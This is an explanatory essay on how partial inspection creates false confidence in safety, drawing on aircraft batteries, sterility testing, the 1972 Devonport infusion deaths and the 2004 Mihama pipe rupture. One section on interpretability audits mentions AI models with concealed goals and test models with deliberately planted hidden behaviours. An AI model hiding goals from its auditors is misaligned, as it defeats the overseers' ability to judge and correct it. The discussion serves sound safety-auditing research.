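# How partial inspection creates false confidence in safety: aviation, medicines, nuclear power and interpretability audits of AI

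## What an inspection shows and what a clearance assumes

Manufacturers, operators and regulators rely on inspections to decide whether an aircraft may fly, a batch of tablets may go on sale or a reactor may restart after refuelling. An inspector who reports no fault has established only that a certain method, applied to certain places on a certain day, found none. The people who act on the report usually need to know that there are no faults that matter. The report fully supports that conclusion only if the inspector looked everywhere a fault could be and would have noticed any fault that was there, and inspectors can seldom claim either.

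A house buyer hires a surveyor to look for dry rot, a fungus that eats timber. Six of the ten rooms have bare floorboards, and the other four have fitted carpets that the seller will not let anyone lift. An inspection's *coverage* is the share of the places where a fault could exist that it examines, here 60 percent if rot is equally likely in every room. Even on bare boards the surveyor will overlook some rot, especially in its early stages. The *probability of detection* is the chance that a method finds a fault of a given kind and size when it examines the place where the fault lies. Suppose it is 80 percent here. A report of no rot is a *clean result*, and if the house has rot after all, it is a *false negative*. A *clearance* is a decision to use, release or keep running a product because of an inspection, such as the buyer's decision to sign the contract because of the report. On these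 figures the surveyor has a 48 percent chance of finding a single patch of rot (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), even if everything in the report is accurate, including what it says about the four carpeted rooms.

### Who inspects what

An aviation authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design before airlines may fly it, and maintenance staff then check each aircraft at intervals throughout its working life. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes this oversight as combining prior approval of new design elements, simulator and flight tests with human pilots, and compulsory reporting of accidents and major incidents. The manufacturer and its suppliers do much of the testing and analysis behind a design approval, and the authority reviews their work.

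Medicines go through two kinds of inspection. The manufacturer sets the tests its drug must pass and, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tests each batch before release. FDA staff also inspect how factories around the world make drugs, choosing some sites because patients or companies have reported defective drugs. According to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, if a company breaks the manufacturing rules, its drugs are legally "adulterated", even though there may be nothing wrong with the drugs themselves.

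Nuclear operators periodically examine a reactor's pipes, vessels, pumps and valves throughout its life, a practice known as in-service inspection. In the United States, federal rules require operators to follow the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' inspection code. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draft guide *Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking for Inservice Inspections of Piping* (2020) states that the purpose is to find damage that has developed in service and might lead to leaks and ruptures. Inspectors look at a component, test its surface for cracks with dyes, magnetic particles or electric currents, or send ultrasound or X-rays through the metal to find flaws inside it. They mostly examine welds, which are the most likely places for manufacturing defects and often carry high stress, although the NRC adds that some kinds of damage have nothing to do with welds.

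### Why inspection is nearly always partial

Some tests destroy what they test, such as dissolving a tablet, so a manufacturer can test only a sample of each batch. In FDA's example, a manufacturer tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, or one in 20,000. A sample of that size can be good evidence about a fault that runs through the whole batch, but it is very weak evidence about a fault in a few dozen tablets. FDA concludes that "testing alone is not adequate to ensure quality", so it regulates the factory as well.

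With reactors, the obstacle is more often access. According to a position paper from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ, 2024), a body led by electricity companies, the designers of the 1950s and 1960s did not expect anyone to inspect a plant during its life, so many welds are where people and tools can hardly reach. Crews must first put up scaffolding and strip off insulation, and where the code calls for X-rays, all other work in the area has to stop. Inspectors also receive a dose of radiation. Examining fewer pipe welds also saves about $200,000 a year for each reactor, according to *Reduce Piping Inspection Costs and Worker Exposure through Risk-Informed In-Service Inspection Methodology* (2021) from EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

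The codes therefore rely on sampling. Under the American code, as summarised in EPRI's *XI.M1 (NUREG-1801 R1)*, a copy of an NRC text from 2005, inspectors examine the welds of at least one pump in each group of similar pumps. Inside the reactor vessel, they look at the surfaces that normal refuelling work exposes. They examine a selection of pipe welds in the first inspection period and return to the same welds in every later one. This is a sensible way to see whether a known flaw is growing, but a weld left out at the start can go unexamined for decades. Inspectors do check every part of the pressure boundary for leaks, but a leak check finds a crack only after it has gone through the wall.

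None of this amounts to negligence, and a smaller inspection can be the better one. The Swedish plant Ringhals switched from choosing inspection sites by safety class to choosing them by risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure combined with its consequences. ENIQ credits the change with halving the estimated frequency of core damage and cutting workers' radiation dose by 58 percent over ten years. ENIQ's members have an interest in lighter inspection programmes, but the reasoning is sound, because effort moves to where it does the most good. Under the NRC draft guide, however, staff would still require some inspection of the main coolant pipes even if an operator's calculations showed that none was needed, because calculations can't include a failure mechanism that nobody has thought of yet.

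### Probative blindness

Partial coverage does no harm as long as the people who rely on an inspection remember that it was partial. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied what happens when they forget. Regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger just as readily. Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for cases where this assumption fails and an activity gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They define it as a property of a particular test or review, carried out by particular people at a particular time, so a technique that works well in one place can give false confidence in another.

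To count, an activity must actually have taken place, somebody must have expected it to produce new information about safety, and it must have left the beliefs of the decision-makers unchanged. In their case studies the two researchers also required a link to a cause of the accident. They then ruled out four failures that look similar:

- Nobody performed the activity. A missing test is a different problem from a blind one.
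- The activity did raise the alarm, and the organisation failed to act on it.
- Nobody meant the activity to find anything out, as with a safety poster campaign.
- The activity was poor but had no bearing on the accident in question.

The clearest case is the battery of the Boeing 787. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. In 2006 the supplier, GS Yuasa, had driven a steel nail through one cell of a battery to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this single documented test that a failure in one cell would not spread to its neighbours, although the battery was a development version and was not tested at its maximum operating temperature. GS Yuasa also CT-scanned every finished battery for debris and for wrinkles in the windings, but investigators later found that the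 scanner's resolution was too coarse to show either. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, based its risk analysis on GS Yuasa's conclusion. Boeing reviewed the suppliers' analysis, the FAA reviewed Boeing's, and neither caught the error. The finished assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but the two failures came within the fleet's first 52,000 hours.

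Of the four organisations that had looked, the last three mostly examined paperwork that relied on the first one's check with a nail, so these were not four independent checks.

Their other cases are the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the space shuttle *Columbia* and an Australian programme of subsidised home insulation in which four installers died. Auditors inspected fewer than one percent of the insulation installations during the programme's first phase, and they were looking for fraud, mostly by checking documents. Rae and Alexander use all four cases to identify several ways an activity can fail to change people's beliefs. Sometimes the analysis is wrong, as with the nail test. Sometimes people get a bad result and blame the test. The Deepwater Horizon crew checked the well's cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe, which should have stayed low but kept rising. The crew attributed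 this to a "bladder effect", pressure from outside squeezing the pipe, and accepted a reading from a different line. Managers may also hold unwelcome findings to a stricter standard than welcome ones, as when NASA managers asked engineers to prove that the foam which hit *Columbia* had made the flight unsafe. Doubts can also be lost as a finding moves up the hierarchy, which happened to the misgivings of the team that assessed the foam damage.

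The concept is therefore wider than partial inspection. The Deepwater Horizon crew ran a test that worked and got a bad result, but they convinced themselves that the result was good.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that can cause false confidence in safety. The first is a strong prior belief that the system is safe. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service and had never seen one overheat uncontrollably, so it had little reason to expect trouble from a nail. Another is a shift of attention from safety to compliance. They counted 58 uses of "compliance" in the official report on the Boston fire, against 18 of "risk". The other five are a definition of success as finding no problems, a wish for certainty and closure, a lack of the skills the technique demands, distance between the safety analysts and the people who design or run the system, and a schedule or budget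 that leaves no room to fix any problems found.

One of Rae and Alexander's criteria, that an inspection leaves beliefs unchanged, is awkward because a competent inspection of a sound product does the same. They avoid judging beliefs by their truth, which usually comes out only afterwards, and rely on the required link to an accident to separate failed inspections from good ones. Where no accident has happened, unchanged belief cannot distinguish an informative clean result from an empty one. To tell them apart, one has to ask what the inspector would have reported if the fault had been there, which depends on coverage and probability of detection.

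The evidence has limits that apply to almost any lesson from accidents. Rae and Alexander chose four disasters because they were well documented, and accepted the official reports' causal claims at face value. They made no comparison with projects that ended well, and they present their seven conditions as "cautious hypotheses". They also note that the conditions prevail in many, perhaps most, organisations that run safety-critical systems. That is worrying, but it also means that the conditions alone cannot predict an accident, since most of those organisations do not have one in a given year. Hindsight also distorts the record. A witness who testifies "I should have known" is describing what they think after the event, and a warning that looks obvious in an inquiry report may have been one of hundreds at the time. Accident files are good evidence of how a clean result misled people but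 poor evidence of how often this happens, because nobody holds an inquiry into the clean results that were right or the false negatives that never led to harm.

### Interpretability audits

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal computations to judge whether the model is safe. Auditors look inside because a model's answers may not reveal everything that matters, such as a concealed goal. They can practise on test models with *planted behaviours*, which are hidden goals or habits that researchers train into a model on purpose. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 such language models.

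People compare such audits with the older regimes because in both, somebody examines part of a complicated product and somebody else decides whether to release it. Brundage and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power, food safety and consumer testing for their proposal, though they do not treat these regimes as models in every respect. They warn against "abstraction errors", meaning judging a whole system or company from an isolated component. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites medicines, healthcare and finance as sectors that already monitor continuously, where a single audit would soon go out of date.

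A serious objection to the comparison is that the nuclear and pharmaceutical regimes certify people's understanding of systems whose theoretical principles are well known, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes. A reactor inspector knows a good deal about how steel cracks and can list the welds. Nobody has a comparable list of the places in a language model where a hidden goal could be encoded, so an auditor may not know what share of them the audit examined. If so, the AI case is harder than the precedents, and their failures are more likely to apply to it than their successes.

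### How a partial inspection misleads

The house survey has room for all the main errors.

- The buyer may simply overrate a clean result, even with the coverage and the probability of detection written on the front page.
- The rot may be under one of the carpets.
- The surveyor may look straight at a rotten board and take it for a sound one.
- The surveyor may measure damp, because rot needs damp to grow. Damp is then a *stand-in measure*, a property that people test because it usually goes with the one that matters. A board that has since dried out can pass the test and still give way.
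- The mortgage lender may treat a survey of six rooms as permission to lend on ten.
- The buyer may cancel the insurance against rot because the survey was clean. This is *safeguard displacement*, the weakening or removal of other protections on the strength of a clean result, and it can leave the buyer worse off than with no survey at all.

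## How much a clean result should raise confidence

Coverage and probability of detection together determine how much a clean result should raise confidence. Under simple assumptions, a few lines of arithmetic give both this increase and the chance of a clean result.

### Testing a sample

Suppose a share p of the units in a lot is faulty. A unit drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. If the lot is large, removing one unit barely changes the faulty share, so the second is also sound with probability 1 − p, and both are sound with probability (1 − p)². For n units, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ.

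FDA's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* is guidance for manufacturers who sterilise a drug and its container separately and then bring them together. It includes a worked example of a sterility test, in which a laboratory puts sampled units in conditions where microorganisms should grow and watches for growth. If 0.1 percent of a 10,000-unit lot is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20 units, the lot passes 98 percent of the time (0.999²⁰ = 0.980). The US Pharmacopeia, the source of the standard method, claims only that the test catches a lot with 10 percent contamination about nine times out of ten. The same calculation gives 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). At 1 percent contamination, or 100 bad units, 82 percent of lots would pass.

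The size of the lot hardly affects these figures. Twenty units from a lot of a million are about as informative as 20 from 10,000, because the chance of finding contamination depends mainly on the number tested, not the fraction. For a 95 percent chance of catching the lot with ten contaminated units, the laboratory would have to test, and therefore destroy, about 2,600 of the 10,000. The formula gives 3,000 because it ignores how removing units changes what is left, which matters with a sample that large.

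BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022) points out that even testing the whole lot would not prove it sterile, because some microorganisms may not grow under laboratory conditions. Under the European Pharmacopoeia, a satisfactory result means only that no microorganism turned up "in the sample examined in the conditions of the test". It does not rule out contamination in untested units, or microorganisms in the sample that the test failed to detect.

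The same formula shows how bad a lot could still be after n clean tests. The upper limit is the fault rate p at which n clean units in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can put an upper limit of about 3 percent on its rate, at 95 percent confidence. For the 20 clean vials, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 14 percent, which would be a terrible contamination rate for an injectable drug.

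"95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a run this clean would occur at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below the limit.

The rule is also easy to misuse in a way that overstates risk. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the overstatement grows when people combine several probabilities. For example, suppose a machine has five essential components, each of which has passed 100 tests without a failure. Adding the five 3 percent limits suggests that the machine might fail 15 percent of the time. But a machine with that failure rate would almost certainly have failed at least one of the 500 tests, and the correct limit for the total is still about 3 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar criticism and concludes that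 it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that analysts should start from everything they already know and update it.

### Updating a belief

Let p be the *prior*, the probability that somebody gives to a product having a fault before the inspection. Let c be the coverage and d the probability of detection. If the product has a fault, the inspectors find it when they examine the place where it lies and the method detects it, which has probability c × d.

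Suppose p is 10 percent, c is 30 percent and d is 80 percent. Of 1,000 such products, 100 have a fault. The inspectors find 24 of these (30 percent of 100 is 30, and 80 percent of 30 is 24). They report the other 976 products as clean, and 76 of those have a fault. So after a clean result the chance of a fault is 76/976, or about 7.8 percent. In symbols:

chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

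The numerator is the chance that there is a fault and the inspectors miss it. The denominator is the chance of a clean result, whether or not there is a fault. The formula leaves out false alarms, which is reasonable if somebody follows up every alarm and clears the false ones.

With full coverage and the same method, the inspectors would find 80 of the 100 faults, and 20 of the 920 products with a clean result would be faulty, or 2.2 percent. The table shows other combinations, all with a prior of 10 percent.

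| Coverage | Probability of detection | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 80% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 2.2% |

The third row is the house survey from the previous section. The second row is the most useful for deciding how to spend an inspection budget. At 30 percent coverage, a perfect instrument would lower the remaining risk only from 7.8 to 7.2 percent, while doubling the coverage with the old instrument would lower it to 5.5 percent.

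How much a clean result should reassure a buyer also depends on the prior. If the buyer put the chance of a fault at 50 percent before the inspection, a clean result from the 30 percent inspection should lower it to 43 percent. If they started at 1 percent, it should fall to about 0.8 percent, so nearly all of their confidence predates the inspection. Two people can therefore read the same accurate report and reasonably disagree about whether to sign.

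Coverage, c, is the chance that the fault lies in an examined place, which may differ from the share of the surface or the number of welds examined. If engineers examine the 30 percent of places that carry 70 percent of the risk, c is 0.7 and a clean result leaves a 4.7 percent chance of a fault. If they examine the 30 percent that are easiest to reach, and those carry only 10 percent of the risk, a clean result leaves a 9.3 percent chance. Choosing inspection sites by risk, as the Ringhals plant did, therefore makes a clean result more informative, but only if the engineers are right about where the risk is.

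### The largest crack an inspector can miss

Big cracks are easier to find than small ones, so aviation engineers plot a method's probability of detection as a curve against crack size. The probability is near zero for tiny cracks, climbs steeply over a middle range of sizes and levels off near 100 percent. To draw the curve, engineers run a *blind trial*, in which inspectors examine specimens with faults known only to the organisers.

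The standard American guide is the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which covers engines, airframes and ground vehicles. It calls for at least 60 cracked sites if inspectors report only a hit or a miss, or 40 if the instrument gives a measurable signal. It also calls for at least three times as many uncracked sites, to discourage guessing and to count false alarms. Organisers should choose inspectors at random from those who do the job, and using only the best one is "unacceptable". The purpose is to find the largest crack that the system can miss rather than the smallest it can find.

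Engineers usually summarise the curve by the crack size that inspectors find 90 percent of the time. A trial only gives an estimate of this size, and the best estimate is too small about half the time. Engineers therefore quote a larger size, called the "90/95" crack size, which is calculated so that it would exceed the true one in 95 percent of similar trials. If it is 2 millimetres for some method, inspectors could still miss one 2-millimetre crack in ten, and they will miss smaller ones more often.

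*NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a quick way to check an inspector against this standard. The inspector examines 29 cracks of about the same size, mixed with uncracked specimens, and must find all 29. The number comes from the sampling formula. An inspector who finds exactly 90 percent of such cracks would find all 29 only 4.7 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), but would find all of 28 just over 5 percent of the time. Even an inspector who finds 95 percent of such cracks would pass the 29-crack test less than a quarter of the time.

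NASA's rules are a good model for how to read a clean result. Engineers assume that the part contains a crack of the 90/95 size, in the worst place and at the worst angle, and calculate whether the part would survive its working life. The inspection justifies assuming that any crack is no bigger than that, but not that the part has no crack.

### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations all depend on assumptions that often fail in practice, including the assumption that d is known. In 2022 Parker and colleagues traced the standard crack sizes that NASA uses for most of its crewed spacecraft back to trials from the early 1970s. The main trial used 420 cracks and five to seven inspectors for each method. Technicians had first etched the specimens with chemicals, which made many of the cracks visible to the naked eye, and the trial included no uncracked specimens. The original analysts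 also pooled cracks of very different sizes to get a big enough sample. When Parker and colleagues redid the analysis with modern methods, the standard crack size for X-ray inspection rose from 70 percent of the metal's thickness to 83 percent. Most of the other standard sizes were also too optimistic. The size for dye inspection held up, but only because of a square-root error made in 1973.

NASA knows of no failure in nearly 50 years that resulted from these sizes, so the error was probably small compared with its other safety margins. But this value of d was about as well documented as any in industry, and it was wrong for decades. Later trials have measured detection rates far below what inspectors expected.

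Another assumption is that misses are independent. If an inspector misses a crack because it is tightly closed or lies at an awkward angle, a second inspection will probably miss it for the same reason. When each inspection finds 80 percent of cracks, two inspections will leave only 4 percent undetected if misses are random, but up to 20 percent if they have a shared cause. The Department of Defense lists "Repeated inspections improve POD" (probability of detection) as a common misconception.

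The sampling formula also assumes that every unit has the same chance of selection. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 vials are contaminated. As before, a random sample of 20 will miss this 12 percent of the time. Now suppose a torn glove contaminated one unbroken run of 1,000 vials, and the technician takes all 20 samples in a row from a single point on the line. That point has about a 90 percent chance of falling outside the contaminated run, in which case the lot passes. The 20 vials provide about as much information as one. A random sample would still miss the contamination only 12 percent of the time, but technicians working to a deadline rarely take one. FDA therefore tells manufacturers to take units from the beginning, middle and end of the run and from around any intervention in the process. The contaminated infusion bottles that reached a hospital in Devonport, England, in 1972 were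 a cluster of this sort.

Clustering distorts the updating formula in much the same way. Suppose that faulty products typically have three faults each, and keep the earlier figures of 30 percent coverage, 80 percent detection and a 10 percent prior. If the faults are in unrelated places, the inspectors have three separate chances to find one. They miss all three 44 percent of the time (0.76³), so a clean result leaves a 4.7 percent chance that the product is faulty. If the faults are side by side, the inspectors examine all of them or none. They then miss all three 70 percent of the time, and a clean result leaves a 7.2 percent chance that the product is faulty. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the faults were in unrelated places would calculate a reduction in that chance almost twice as large as the correct one.

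### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). An aircraft also has many such systems.

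By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Estimating the failure rate would take even longer, because it requires far more than one failure.

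Debugging doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure rate of a program fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug would cause failures less often than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

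Another popular idea is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But nobody can check that the failures are independent without the testing that redundancy was meant to avoid. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a failure rate some 300 times too low.

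Separately written programs do fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, it suggests that the input is hard and that other versions may fail on it too. By the same reasoning, if one inspector misses a tightly closed crack, a second may miss it too.

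Littlewood and Strigini's case against proof by testing rests on what an observer should believe after a program has run without failing. They show that an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate should, after t hours without a failure, give the program a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without one. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation first. After only 1,000 such hours, the chance of getting through the next million is about 0.1 percent.

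Engineers do have prior opinions about a program, so Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone would have to believe before the test to give it even odds of lasting a million hours after a clean test of only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer must start out 46 percent confident that the program will last that long, and the test raises this to 50 percent. Nearly all of that confidence predated the test, as it did for the buyer who put the chance of a fault at one in a hundred.

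Littlewood and Strigini accept in principle that a strong prior may be justified, for instance by the developers' excellent record, but they find that such records support less confidence than people think. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12, or 92 percent, which leaves an 8 percent chance that the new product falls short. A long clean test on top of a good record helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

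Some extremely reliable systems exist, and their owners know they are reliable from years of operating many copies. The argument is only that nobody can know this in advance from testing alone. It is weaker for systems that handle inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach their target in 16 months. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would be no faster than normal operation.

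Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the debate after 20 years and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, although others had often quoted them as doing so. Cheap computers had made enormous simulated tests possible, but there was now doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the answers was correct. Official guidance on airliner software asked for good engineering practice and set no numerical failure target, on the grounds that the available methods could not support one. Some defenders of the guidance cited the 1993 argument as proof that this was right. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation is useful when it exposes weak evidence for a system, and that following good practice does not make the evidence any stronger.

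Their preferred solution is to design the whole plant or aircraft so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines assumed that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it looked, and relied on separate safety systems for any further reliability. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, which is feasible. By 2011, however, the protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain was supposed to fail no more than once in every billion times it was needed, compared with a requirement of once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

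## Faults in the parts nobody examined

If an inspection does not cover a fault, a clean result does not change the chance that the fault exists. Setting coverage, c, to zero in the updating formula returns the prior, p, however good the method is and however many items the inspectors examine. In two accidents, nobody noticed that the inspection had missed the faulty part. At a British medicines factory, testers took their samples from a part of the load that did not have the fault. At a Japanese nuclear power station, the faulty part was not on the inspection list.

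### Devonport, 1972

Five patients died at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth between 29 February and 2 March 1972, after receiving drips of dextrose, a sugar solution. According to Hansard (1972), the record of debates in Parliament, doctors found within days that all the fluid came from one sub-batch, which Evans Medical had made at Speke in Liverpool.

Evans Medical had sterilised the bottles the year before in an autoclave, a chamber that heats its load with pressurised steam. The official inquiry, summarised in *Documentation and Records* (Patel and Chotai, 2011), found that the firm maintained the machine poorly and that staff did not properly understand how it worked. They regularly departed from the written instructions, often to make up for malfunctioning equipment, and had passed on one change in procedure by word of mouth. People used to working around a faulty machine are likely to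 discount an odd reading from it. Whatever the reason, the firm accepted the sterilising cycle as good.

According to the Science Museum in London, which has two bottles from the batch, a fault in the machine meant that only the bottles on the top two shelves were properly sterile. The firm tested bottles from the load but took them all from the top shelf. The tests found nothing wrong, and the firm issued the whole batch.

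The bottom of an autoclave is a likely place for such a failure. *Autoclaves and their dangers and safety in laboratories* describes a type in which steam enters near the top. Steam is lighter than air, so it fills the chamber from the top and pushes the air out through a drain at the bottom. Any air left behind collects around the lowest part of the load and keeps it cool.

The bottles then sat in storage for about 11 months. Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973), in *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, took bacteria from the bottles and grew them in the same fluid at room temperature. Some species reached about ten million per millilitre in three weeks, and 10,000 to 100,000 per millilitre remained after 11 months. At least four of the patients died of endotoxic shock, a reaction to poisons that such bacteria release.

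A lower-shelf bottle was easy to recognise by its cap. The heat of a proper cycle turned the aluminium dull, but the cap on the museum's contaminated bottle is still shiny. The firm might have caught the fault by looking at one bottle from the bottom of the load.

Nobody established how many people the batch harmed. The MP David Owen told Parliament that the firm had sent out 666 bottles, that investigators had traced only 155, and that a third of those were contaminated. If a third of the other 511 were also contaminated, about 170 more contaminated bottles had gone to hospitals. According to Hansard, the health secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, replied that the other bottles had "probably" done no harm. This is weak reassurance, because patients on a drip are already ill and a single unexplained death, unlike the five in three days at Devonport, would not have led many doctors to test the bottle.

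In July 1972 Parliament received the Clothier Committee's *Report of the Committee appointed to inquire into the circumstances* (1972). Joseph read out its main conclusion, which blamed the Devonport disaster chiefly on people at Evans Medical, for faults ranging from carelessness to bad management of staff and equipment. The committee also thought that too many people believed sterilising fluids to be an easy job for unskilled workers with little supervision, a view it called "wrong in every respect". Joseph concluded that inspection could be only part of the country's protection. MHRA's *Quality Culture* (2019), a blog post from the British medicines regulator, reads the report the same way. John Turner, commenting on the post, accepts that inspections can't guarantee safety but argues that they have made such disasters much less likely. Factory inspections had only just begun in Britain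 in 1972, so Devonport is weak evidence about how well they work.

The committee's finding explains why the autoclave failed, but the sampling was a separate problem. Even careful, well-managed staff would have passed the batch if they had taken their test bottles from the top shelf.

Evans Medical had also had a warning of a kind in 1966, when it recalled 150,000 bottles of a similar fluid, probably because of faulty seals. It then tightened its rules for stoppers and sealing rings and improved its quality control, but better seals could not make up for a failure to heat bottles to the right temperature.

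### Sample size and representativeness

Suppose a third of the bottles in a load are contaminated, as with the Devonport bottles, and the laboratory's test always detects contamination. If the tester picks n bottles at random from the whole load, the chance of missing the problem is (2/3)ⁿ. If the tester picks only from the top shelf, where every bottle is sterile, the test will miss the problem however many bottles are sampled.

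| Bottles tested | Chance of passing the load, random sample | Chance of passing the load, top shelf only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 100% |
| 5 | 13% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 100% |

The number of bottles tested is the *sample size*. A bigger sample reduces the risk of missing a fault by chance. A sample is *representative* with respect to a fault if faulty units are as likely to be in it as sound ones, and making a sample bigger doesn't make it representative. Evans Medical could have tested every bottle on the top shelf and been almost certain, correctly, that the top shelf was sterile. The danger is that a large sample looks more convincing. A report of 200 clean bottles would have reassured a hospital more than a report of five, although neither would have covered the lower shelf.

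The top-shelf tests would probably have revealed an autoclave that hadn't heated at all, or badly sealed bottles throughout the load. The same sample can therefore cover one fault well and another not at all.

A tester who knew that shelves heat differently could have done better than the random sample by testing only three bottles, one from each shelf. Random selection needs more bottles, but it works even when nobody has guessed where the fault is.

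Selkon, Sisson and Ingham (1979), in *The use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids*, tested sterilisation where it was most likely to fail. Over 14 months in Newcastle, they monitored 1,027 cycles in four autoclaves, each time placing two bottles containing heat-resistant bacterial spores in the parts of the chamber that earlier measurements had shown to be coolest. If the spores later grew, the cycle had failed. This happened in 56 cycles, in five separate episodes, and the team eventually found a real fault in every episode. Ordinary sterility tests on the products of those 56 cycles found contamination only once.

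The two tests differed in more than the position of the bottles. The spore bottles contained tough bacteria by design, while a badly heated bottle of dextrose may never have contained any bacteria. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from using the coolest spots. It does suggest that the random-sample column in the table is too optimistic, because real sterility tests are far from perfect. But position clearly mattered in some cases. In one, the bottle that revealed the fault was at the bottom and back of the chamber, where a sticking valve had affected the heating even though the temperature chart looked normal.

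In the longest episode, the charts showed both autoclaves holding 115°C for at least 30 minutes, and so did a more elaborate six-channel recorder. Selkon and colleagues first suspected that their spores were too heat-resistant, and rechecked them. After more failures, they sent the recorder back to its manufacturer, who found that it was reading 2°C too high and that the autoclaves were reaching only 113°C.

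### A pipe at Mihama

On 9 August 2004 a pipe burst in the turbine building of Mihama Unit 3, a reactor owned by the Kansai Electric Power Company (KEPCO). In the building, 105 workers were preparing for an inspection scheduled to begin five days later. Steam and scalding water killed five of them and injured six.

The pipe that broke at Unit 3 of Japan's Mihama nuclear power station was in the secondary circuit, which carries the water and steam that drive the turbine and is separate from the water that cools the reactor core. The pipe had been in use since the plant opened in December 1976, and in nearly 28 years nobody had measured the thickness of its wall at the place where it broke. According to NISA's *Secondary Piping Rupture Accident at Mihama Power Station, Unit 3* (2005), the final report of Japan's nuclear regulator, the wall was 10 millimetres thick when new and had worn down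 to 0.4 millimetres at its thinnest point. The technical standard required at least 4.7 millimetres.

The cause was a plate that engineers had fitted to measure the flow. The plate has a hole narrower than the pipe, and the drop in pressure across it shows how fast the water is flowing. Water speeds up through the hole and churns on the far side. A thin film of oxide normally protects the inside of a steel pipe, but hot, churning water dissolves the film and carries it away. The steel then corrodes to form a new film, which the water also removes. Carbon steel is especially prone to this at about 140°C, the temperature of the water at Mihama. In computer models, the wear was worst a little over one pipe diameter beyond the plate, roughly where the investigators found it. The layout of the pipes also made the water swirl more strongly in this pipe than in the parallel one, where the wall at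 the same place had worn to 1.8 millimetres.

The water chemistry was within its limits despite the wear, and KEPCO found no unusual readings from before the rupture. In the investigators' simulation, the hole reached its full size about a hundredth of a second after the wall broke. Only a thickness measurement at that spot was likely to have given useful warning.

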